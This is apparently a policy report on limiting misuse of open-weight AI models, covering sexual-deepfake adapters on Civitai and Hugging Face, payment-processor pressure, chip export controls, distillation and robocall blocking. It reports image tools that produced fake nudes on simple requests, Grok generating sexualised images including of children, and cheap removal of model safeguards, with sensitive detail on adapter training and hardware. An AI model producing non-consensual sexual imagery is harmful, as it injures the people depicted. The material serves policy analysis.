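After a developer publishes a model's weights, the sites that host copies and the firms that process those sites' payments could still limit its spread. The best evidence of how well that works comes from sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people who did not consent to them. People have used downloadable models to make them on a large scale since 2022. In 2025 payment companies pressured the main hosting site into changing its rules, and researchers have since tracked some of the models it deleted.

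### How an image model learns one person's face

A general image model turns a written description into a picture. The two open-weight families that matter most here are Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and Flux, released in August 2024. Both can produce a convincing picture of an invented person but usually do badly at depicting a specific named person.

An *adapter*, a small file of extra weights trained on photographs of that person, fixes this. Most are made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The general model's weights stay the same, and the adapter steers its pictures towards one face and body. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found creators who reported using as few as 20 photographs. One online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on consumer hardware.

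The creator then uploads the file to a hosting site, usually under the person's name, with sample pictures and search tags. Anyone can download it, load it into a free general model and make as many pictures as they like. The main site for these files was Civitai, which had about 3 million registered users by November 2024, according to Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer's *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026).

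An adapter is hard to police because its file doesn't show what images it is meant to produce. Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people, but the rule covered what visitors could see on its pages. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model with innocent sample pictures could stay up even when its tags made its purpose obvious.

### Counting the models

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every Civitai model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. They also labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using the models' names and descriptions. About 2,080 depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Civitai hosted roughly 90% of these models, though the researchers filtered the two sites slightly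 differently.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total using a different method. They found 221,304 adapters on Civitai in January 2025 and classed about 15% of them, or around 33,000, as imitations of particular people.

The number of these models that people used to make sexual images is unknown. Creators tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but the site's rules gave them a reason to avoid such words. Download counts don't show this either, since someone who downloads a model may make no images with it or thousands.

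Tips for all 34,439 models, 975 of them uploaded by one user, came to about $1,500, or four cents per model. Most uploaders therefore seem to have been volunteers, with almost no income for a payment company to cut off. But Civitai needed a card processor to sell memberships and its on-site currency, Buzz.

### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai also let users offer Buzz for a model or picture they wanted. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 of these public requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for a real person's likeness, 289 of them for a woman's. Payments were small here too, averaging $6 for adult requests of all kinds. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but they continued.

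Payment companies had more effect. In April 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money on the likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, which stopped serving the site on May 22, a day before the date Civitai gave users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

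That same day, Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban covered even harmless pictures, such as fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

Civitai's announcement also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. But payments explain the timing better, because the Act gave platforms a year to prepare, while Civitai wrote that its prospective payment partners required the change and that it "has to be completed this week". The ban was a condition for getting new card payments, and it did not win back the processor that had just left.

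Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which drew on data from Wagner and Cetinic. Hawkins and colleagues had counted only 34,439, but users were adding almost 2,400 a month by December 2024. At that rate, they would have added about 12,000 more by late May, which accounts for most of the difference.

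Many creators moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art. That July it "temporarily" restricted pornography and celebrity models, also blaming payment processors (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). Moving between commercial sites therefore did little to help creators avoid the restrictions, because both sites needed to accept card payments.

Payment companies answer to no voter or judge for what they refuse to handle, and they have put the same pressure on lawful material that uses no real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how this happened to games on Steam and Itch.io. A site under this pressure has good reason to ban too much, as Civitai did with Indiana Jones, because a mistaken deletion hurts it less than losing its card payments.

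### What happened to the deleted models

Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily". Volunteers had already begun copying the models, and Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their own files. By July 2025 more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model" that did not reveal whom they depicted. A separate website let people look up a model's old Civitai page and find the new copy.

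About a tenth of the known models had come back in two months. This is a minimum, because it leaves out copies on other sites and on people's own computers. It also counts every model equally, although volunteers would presumably save the popular ones first.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) followed a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people trade sexual deepfakes. Almost all the adult AI models shared there came through a single archive site. Of the models on that site, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

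The two figures are compatible because 63% is the share of models in circulation that a host had deleted, while a tenth is the share of deleted models that had returned to one site. A volunteer archive can save a minority of the deleted files and still supply most of what active users want.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting and archive sites for image models that their creators advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 in data through May 2026. One archive held 8,318 of them, including 997 that were no longer on Civitai but were still available through the archive.

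Only 935 of the 23,947 models were likenesses of real people. This figure is not comparable with the 34,439 on Civitai alone in 2024, so the difference does not show a collapse. Wang and colleagues searched for terms drawn from the sites' rules and could easily have missed a model with only an actress's name on its page. The figure of 29,000 models in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) may be too high, because it counts results on Civitai and Hugging Face for search terms that include "realistic", and many of those models may be harmless.

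Wang and colleagues also report a burst of copying from Civitai to the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules and a month before it banned depictions of real people. They describe this as a migration of creators, but everything in the archive comes from other sites, so its operators or helpers may have done the copying without the creators. Either way, a month's warning before a ban gives people time to save what they want.

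### Hugging Face's rules and record

The archive depends on Hugging Face, which stores many of the files it indexes. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of those files to 942 collections uploaded by 424 accounts. Hugging Face is large enough to deal with a few hundred accounts, so it could still restrict this part of the supply.

Hugging Face could also find copies automatically. Civitai labels each file with a *hash*, a code calculated from the file's contents that can be used to identify it. Wang and colleagues suggest that hosting sites share the hashes of models they ban, so that each site can recognise files the others have removed. This would catch only exact copies, but most files in an archive made to preserve the originals are exact copies.

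It is less clear whether Hugging Face's rules prohibit these models. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly all of these models. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in the policy, only bans on sexual content made without consent or used for harassment. Either the policy changed between the two readings or its wording allows both interpretations. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions about the 5,000 models.

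Its enforcement relies heavily on user reports, which suit a harassing comment better than a file called "Test model", because users can't tell from the name what the file is for. In 62% of the collections that Wang and colleagues traced, the page had no description.

A site can do better when it tries. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and they found no model on it for photorealistic pictures of minors. (Wang and colleagues later put 1,105 models across the eight sites in a category for sexual content involving minors. They don't say how many were photorealistic, and they relied on an AI classifier reading the models' descriptions.)

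Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small apps that run in a browser. In July 2026 the European group AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools there, and seven produced a fake nude in response to a simple request, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). France's commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 3% of the tools had any moderation. That figure must cover a larger group of tools, since 3% of nine is less than one.

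*Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) wrongly applies the result to the majority of the site's models. Nine popular editing tools are weak evidence about the rest of a very large library. They do reflect on the company, because Hugging Face can switch off an app on its own site for everyone at once and so can't argue that the files are already beyond its control.

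### The lesson from email spam

Older evidence on payment pressure comes from email spam, much of which advertised pills, fake luxury goods and pirated software around 2010. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods from the advertised websites and recorded which bank received each card payment. A handful of banks handled nearly all the sales. Spammers could replace a blocked web address within hours for a few dollars, but finding a new bank willing to take their business took much more time and money.

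*Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) then followed these payments for two years while owners of the copied brands reported sellers to the card networks. The networks pressed the banks, which closed accounts. Some sellers went out of business or dropped the brands that complained. Others found another bank and began screening customers more carefully to keep out investigators making test purchases.

The method worked because spammers needed a payment for every sale, much as a robocaller needs a carrier for every call. Closing an account hurt even a seller who did not intend to obey the law. It also put the duty on banks and card networks, which could lose licences and contracts.

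In Civitai's case, payment pressure did change the company's conduct, and quickly. But Civitai was the compliant actor, or at least compliant enough to delete 50,000 models when its income depended on it. The people who had copied those models had no accounts for payment companies to close, so the same pressure could not be applied to them.

### Services and copied files

The closest equivalent of the spam shop is a *nudify* service, a website or app that turns an uploaded photograph into a fake nude, usually for a fee. Some charge as little as six cents a picture, according to research that Cui and colleagues cite. A customer needs no skill and no model, but does need the service each time. This is how the possible targets compare:

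| Target | What it needs to keep going | What outside pressure can stop | What is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudify service | Customers' payments, servers, a web address | Every new picture from that service | Pictures already made, rival services |
| Hosting site such as Civitai | Income for staff and servers | New downloads from that site | Every copy already downloaded |
| Volunteer archive | Storage, often from another company | Downloads of the files that company removes | Copies stored elsewhere |
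| Person with a saved model | A good enough computer | Very little | The ability to make more pictures |

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that help people make, find or sell sexual deepfakes, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. A nudify service depends on several of these and can be restricted through them. In 2025, attorneys general from 47 states wrote to payment companies and search engines asking them to do more against sexual deepfakes.

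Authorities have also taken action against the sites directly. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of a group of nudify websites in 2024. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 websites that hosted sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Those sites displayed finished images, so the seizure did not affect the tools used to make them. MrDeepFakes, once the best-known site of this kind, closed in May 2025, and its operators blamed the loss of an essential service provider.

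Apple and Google have removed nudify apps from their stores after outsiders reported them. This stops most people from installing the app, but the operator can offer the same service on a website. Removal may matter most for teenagers and other casual users, who might never look for a website. None of these studies measures that effect.

A service can also do far more damage while it operates than a downloadable model. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of xAI's chatbot Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. On the 4chan board, the researchers found 24,105 sexual deepfakes in 41 days. The Grok figure covers a wider range of images, and the board holds only a small part of what people make with open models, so the gap between open and closed models is surely smaller than the difference between these counts. Still, a closed model is safer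 only if the company that runs it uses its control to prevent such images.

Some models are available both as downloadable files and as hosted services. Wang and colleagues found that two companies let customers run 3,930 of the sampled models on the companies' own machines. Those companies could screen what they host, but anyone who wants to avoid such checks can still download the files.

### The Take It Down Act

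The Take It Down Act of 2025 works at a later stage, when someone publishes an image. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it covers AI-made images as well as real ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. (Section 230 otherwise protects websites broadly, as it did the voicemail service.)

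The subscription site Fanvue published its *New Policy* (2026) eight days before the deadline to comply. The policy lets the person in an image, or a representative, request removal by email. Fanvue promises to take the image down within 48 hours, look for similar copies and try to prevent another upload.

The platform doesn't need to know who made the image or with which model. This is a big advantage over rules for deployers, which depend on finding the person who used the model. An image also has to be posted somewhere before many people can see it.

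However, the duty starts with a request, and victims can't send one unless they know about the image. Cui and colleagues found that deepfakes of ordinary people rarely spread beyond the thread where they first appeared, so the people in them may never find out. The duty also doesn't cover the models, because an adapter isn't an image of anyone. A site could comply with the Act and still host thousands of adapters made only to imitate particular women.

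State laws might fill some of these gaps. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that several ban the creation of such images without clearly defining the creator. The creator could be the person who typed the request, the person who trained the adapter or the company behind the general model.

### People who aren't selling anything

Pressure through payment companies is least effective on the 4chan board, because nobody there has to pay. Users post photographs and ask for sexual images, which other users make for free. Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts between late January and early March 2026, at least eight months after Civitai's ban. Stable Diffusion and its larger version, SDXL, accounted for about 42% of the fully synthetic images. Wan, an open-weight model from Alibaba, accounted for two thirds of the videos.

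About 56% of the fakes depicted people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work. The researchers conclude that the abuse has shifted towards people whom users know, though some of the difference comes from where they looked, since MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities. Even without a shift, the 56% matters for Civitai's ban, because the deleted models were mostly of well-known women, for whom there are enough photographs to make an adapter. Newer tools can work from a single picture, so a schoolgirl or a colleague is now as easy to target as a celebrity, and deleting every celebrity adapter would not protect her.

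The mix of models fits this explanation. SDXL, the base for many celebrity adapters, produced 36% of the fake celebrity images but 18% of the others.

Some people in the volunteer community charge for models. Wang and colleagues found one group of linked accounts that had completed 914 commissions for adult and cartoon-character models, with prices and an order form. Card companies could make that business harder to run. But fewer than a quarter of the models in the study linked to any outside site, not counting links to copies of the model, and many of those links led to social media or chat groups where nothing may have been for sale.

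The 4chan board does depend on skill. Most people who request images can't make them, and a small group produces most of what is posted. One person had posted 780 items. Prosecuting a few of these producers might therefore reduce the supply disproportionately, if the police can identify people on an anonymous forum. Cui and colleagues describe how the producers teach newcomers, so others could replace them in time.

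The threat of prosecution seems to be changing some people's behaviour. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users learning to make images privately as the legal consequences of sharing them grow. Hosts, card companies and platforms cannot see images being made this way. But a law that only drove the practice into private would still prevent some of the harm, because an image that stays on its maker's computer does less damage to the woman in it than one her classmates or employer can find.

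## Computing power as a point of control

Someone with a private copy of a model still needs a machine to run it. A gaming computer is enough for the image models that people use for sexual deepfakes, but the largest language models need chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The American company Nvidia designs most of those chips, and the US government has restricted their export since 2022. How much control this gives depends on whether someone is training a leading model, adapting a published one or running it unchanged.

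### What each use requires

The estimates below are for Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip that companies still rent out widely. It has 80 GB of memory and does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, perhaps 40% of that in practice. GMI Cloud, which rents out such chips, gives a price of $2 an hour in *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs*. Kimi K3 is Moonshot's open-weight model from summer 2026.

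| Use | Hardware | Rough rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model with 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 H100s for a month | $14 million |
| Adapting Kimi K3 with a million tokens of text | 24 or more H100s for a few hours | a few hundred dollars |
| Running Kimi K3 | 24 H100s | $48 an hour |
| Running a small model | A laptop with 32 GB of memory | nothing |

The training row uses 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. One H100 would take about 7 million hours to perform them. California's threshold is ten times higher. Both figures cover only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it.

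Adapting a model takes far less computation than training it. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the model, of which 104 billion are active at a time. At six operations per active parameter for each token, adapting it on a million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one 16-millionth of the training run in the table. One H100 could do that in half an hour if the model fitted into its memory.

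It doesn't fit, and memory also sets the cost of running the model:

1. Each parameter takes about half a byte in the published version, so the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, gives the same figure.
2. Eighteen H100s could just hold the weights. Three standard servers with eight chips each hold 1.92 terabytes, which leaves some working memory.
3. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, the 24 chips cost between $600,000 and $960,000.

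The chip prices come from a Hugging Face user who, in a discussion called *System requirements*, put the minimum at 35 H100s costing up to $1.4 million. Thirty-five chips hold exactly 2.8 terabytes, so the user seems to have assumed one byte per parameter, twice what the published weights need. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use, but that is for serving many customers at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, is K3 with more post-training, so it should need about the same hardware.

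Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take 17.5 GB, so they fit in memory on a 32 GB laptop that costs perhaps $3,000. For each token, the laptop has to read only the active weights, about 1.5 GB. If it reads 100 GB a second, it can generate up to about 65 tokens a second, faster than most people read.

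By the same arithmetic, K3 may be able to run without any AI chips. A server with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory could hold the weights and, reading memory at 500 GB a second, would produce up to ten tokens a second. That is too slow for a business with many customers, but a single user willing to wait could use it.

### Controls on where chips go

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added to the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply the chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are shipped to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of such destinations.

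The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements to many more countries. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it was not enforcing those country-based requirements, although the licence requirement for firms with Chinese parent companies still applied. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips sold to China with case-by-case review. Sales of the most advanced chips remain banned.

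The January conditions, published in the Federal Register, let a seller ship up to half as many units of a chip to China as it ships to customers for use in the United States, which could be a very large number for a popular chip. The buyer must also check its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. This requirement relies on a company in China to police access for the US government, a weakness much like that of the FCC database, where phone companies certified themselves.

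### Renting the chips instead

Export controls on chips apply to the physical goods, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country over the internet. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend the controls to remote access, and the House has passed it.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting part was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

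The proposal does not seem to have become a binding rule. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Companies would have little use for that permission if they already had to report. A small part of the idea survived in the January 2025 rule, which gave cloud companies a new compliance warning sign to watch for when they train advanced models for customers, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

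On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on remote access without the usual period for public comment. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres must identify their end users if they serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need more licences because of the risk that buyers there pass the chips on. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), data centres must also look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences. ABC News reports that the rule took effect at once, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives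 the date as November 19. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

The authorities had moved slowly in the case that lawmakers were discussing that week. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The rule on remote access came about two years after the investigation began. The FCC took about as long, on average, to remove phone companies that ignored trace requests.

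### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Gomes cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US prosecutors broke it up. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that is 4,000 to 6,400 chips. A single developer with all of them could have done the 10²⁵-operation training run in roughly six to ten weeks. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, 75 times as much, but nobody has established how many of the chips from those deals reached China.

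The best sign that the controls cause difficulty is how hard Chinese developers work to get around them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that limited computing power makes it attractive to train on an American model's answers, because the developer can use each expensive answer many times. China also has far less hardware. Gomes cites 2025 Epoch AI figures that put about 15% of the world's AI cluster performance in China and roughly three quarters in the United States.

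But the controls have not kept Chinese developers from publishing the strongest open-weight models, which are only months behind the closed ones. Gomes rightly takes DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models from emerging, though it doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up entirely, or they might have worked less on efficiency and made about the same progress. The loosening of the controls in January 2026 makes their effect even harder to isolate.

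The controls have probably achieved a delay at most, and its length is unknown. A delay matters less for open-weight models than for a weapon that each country has to build itself, because once one Chinese developer has enough chips to train a model, everyone else can download it.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer short of chips can also use *distillation*, in which a stronger "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks and the developer trains a "student" model on the results. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

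AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents that mention the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

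In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. It describes distillation as the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

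Some details of the advisory don't hold up. Its list of the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, in which case the agencies gave the wrong dates or the wrong purpose. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence allows almost any use, so training on its output would be neither secret nor a breach of OpenAI's service terms.

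The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development also goes further than the evidence. Developers pretrain models on trillions of words, so a few billion tokens of copied answers can only be a small part of the training data. They could still matter a lot in post-training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In remarks quoted by Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, also describes it as part of the reason, and this more modest claim is easier to believe.

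China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms for it, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's point about American companies is a fair answer to complaints about the technique, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service, because anyone may download a Chinese open-weight model.

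Distillation is hard to control through chip exports because the student model's developer doesn't need the chips that run the teacher model. An American company runs the teacher on its own hardware and sells the output by the token. The point of control is therefore the AI company, which can close accounts, rather than the chip seller. According to the agencies, Chinese developers buy access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hides where requests come from, and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one.

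In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). However, after American developers tightened access in response to DeepSeek, Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries, according to a committee report described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. People had copied and modified two of the software tools for rerouting requests about 11,000 times.

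The agencies want AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts, which would help against customers who spread their requests across several companies. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that companies give suspected copiers, which could spoil a training set without alerting the copier. But an honest customer whom the company wrongly suspects would pay for worse answers and might never find out, a risk that blocking a phone call does not carry.

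### Cloud companies compared with phone carriers

A few large cloud companies own much of the hardware and know who pays the bill, so they seem to be better chokepoints than phone carriers. The market outside these firms looks more like phone service. Vast.ai rents K3-class machines on demand, and GMI Cloud is one of many smaller firms that offer chips by the hour. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions with AI chips in 30 countries. A customer refused by one company can try another, as robocallers do, and a fraudster can rent a machine in someone else's name.

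Cloud companies also see less than carriers do. A carrier can notice thousands of six-second calls from one customer in its call logs, but a cloud company that rents out 24 chips for an evening sees only that they are busy. The customer might be a hospital summarising records or a gang looking for flaws in a bank's software, and the company can't tell which without reading the customer's data. Many customers pay for assurance that it won't, and some newer systems encrypt the work so that the company can't read it.

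A bigger difference is that a complaint about an illegal robocall gives investigators a place to start. The person who got the call knows when it arrived and which phone company delivered it, and investigators can trace the records back from there. Someone who gets a fraudulent email has no such record of which computer generated it. The cloud company that rented out the computer may have the criminal's name and card number, but investigators would not know to ask for them, so identity checks would help mainly when the police already have a suspect.

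Training a leading model is the exception. A cloud provider will notice a customer renting 10,000 chips for a month, and few such customers have an innocent reason to hide who they are. The November rule and the January 2024 proposal both focus on training at this scale, where a cloud company comes closest to being a chokepoint. It stops being one when the developer publishes the model, and small models never need a cloud company.

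### Limits on unverified workloads

Some researchers want to build the control into the chip. Under *attestation*, a chip produces a signed record of what it has run, which an inspector can check without trusting the owner. Gomes favours combining this with a cap on computing for any job that has no such record. A criminal could still own the chips, but the chips would not run large jobs that nobody had verified. This is meant to work on people who ignore the law, so it would raise d in the formula for R.

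Capping computing power could work well against secret training of large models, because the cap could be very high and still catch it. Gomes also proposes this approach against the removal of safeguards, but removing them takes very little computing power. At full speed, a high-end gaming card could do the arithmetic for training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens in about an hour and a half. A cap low enough to catch this would also stop ordinary businesses, students and probably gamers, unless they all submitted to verification.

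The cap would also apply only to new chips. Millions of existing chips have no such mechanism, and Gomes acknowledges old hardware as a difficulty. The cap would not affect someone running a large model from ordinary server memory. Manufacturers outside the agreement would have a strong incentive to sell chips without it.

### How long hardware keeps the risk concentrated

Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because of the hardware and expertise these models require. That is right if "well-resourced" means able to buy the hardware, but a criminal gang, a small company or a determined individual with savings could afford to rent 24 H100s for $1,152 a day. Expertise is probably the bigger obstacle, since running a model across three servers takes skill, even for someone who downloads a copy with its safeguards already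 removed.

How long the cost of owning the hardware remains an obstacle depends on what gets cheaper. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Gomes, hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, K3's chips, which cost $600,000–$960,000, would take 15 or 16 years to fall to the price of a $3,000 laptop.

But people don't need to run the same model, only one that can do the same things. The index also found that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If K3's abilities get cheaper at that pace, a laptop will be able to run a model as capable as K3 in about two years. This estimate is rough, because part of the price drop came from companies serving many customers at once, which doesn't help a person with one machine. GMI Cloud also advises that a 32-billion-parameter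 model on a single H100 can do most of the coding and reasoning work that teams use Moonshot's earlier K2.6 for, at an eighth of the hardware cost. GMI Cloud rents out both kinds of machine, and everyday work is a much easier test than breaking into a network.

Meanwhile, the biggest models keep growing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, from April 2026, had a trillion parameters, and K3, released a few months later, had 2.8 trillion. So Tse and colleagues will probably remain right about the newest model, while any fixed level of ability becomes available to more people.

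Which of these matters more depends on the harm. Like a delayed release, the need for expensive hardware gives defenders time to fix flaws that hackers could exploit, but it mostly postpones the risk from biological weapons. Models that run on a laptop have been able to write convincing scam messages for some time.

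## Controls where the harm lands: call blocking and DNA synthesis screening

A phone company can block a scam call without knowing who placed it or whether an AI model wrote the script. Some other harms also have a late step that someone other than the wrongdoer can stop. A person who wants to build a dangerous virus may need a company to make the DNA, and a hacker needs a flaw that nobody has fixed. Controls at these steps can work on people who ignore the law, largely regardless of whether they used an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI at all.

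The terminating provider also has a better motive than the originating one, because its customer is the person who answers, who wants fewer scams.

### Numbers that should never place a call

A *do-not-originate list* contains phone numbers that no genuine call should come from. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) allows four kinds: invalid numbers, numbers that no carrier holds, numbers that a carrier holds but no customer uses, and numbers whose owners have asked for blocking, such as a bank or government agency helpline that only takes incoming calls. A call that displays one of these numbers is almost certainly spoofed, so a carrier can block it with little risk of stopping a call that anyone wanted.

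The FCC has let carriers block such calls since 2017 and ordered gateway providers to block them in 2022. Since December 15, 2025, every US provider on a call's route has had to block them, according to the FCC's *Effective Date for Rule Requiring All Providers to Block* (2025).

There is no official list, and each provider may keep its own as long as it is reasonable. Somos, a company that wanted a fuller compulsory list, told the FCC that about 70% of possible ten-digit numbers belong to no carrier. The FCC refused to require one because some older equipment can hold only a limited number of entries, and because a slow update could block calls from someone who just got a new number. It expects gaps in each list to matter less than they seem to, since a call usually crosses several networks with different lists.

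A complete blocking list would stop at least 70% of calls from a spoofer who made up ten-digit numbers at random. But it would not have stopped Steve Kramer, whose New Hampshire calls displayed a real person's number, or anyone who rents a genuine number. The Congressional Research Service says the lists must also include numbers linked to past fraud, but the FCC's order does not mention that category. Carriers mostly handle those numbers with spam filters.

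YouMail's totals can't show what the new rule achieved, because robocalls in October 2025 were already 24% lower than a year earlier, two months before the rule took effect.

### How a complaint becomes a spam label

Spam filters assess a phone number by its record. When someone reports an unwanted call to the FTC, the agency publishes the number shown on the caller ID, the call's time and topic, and whether it was a robocall. Blocking companies add the number to their own lists, often after checking it against other evidence, and the next person called from that number sees a warning or never hears the phone ring. Several companies told the FTC that the daily data had improved their filters.

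So a complaint to the Registry can help even if the caller has never heard of the Registry. But somebody has to get the call first, and a caller who changes numbers quickly can stay ahead of the complaints.

Carriers also look for suspicious patterns, such as many calls from one number in a short time, or the same caller ID on calls from several places. These patterns are weaker evidence than an entry on a do-not-originate list, so they usually lead to a "spam likely" label or a closer look. The FCC considered requiring carriers to block calls on this kind of evidence but declined in February 2025. Customers have to switch on many of the tools themselves, and D'Attaray (2026) reports in *FCC Releases 'How-To' Robocall Blocking Guides* that the agency published step-by-step instructions for doing so in September 2026.

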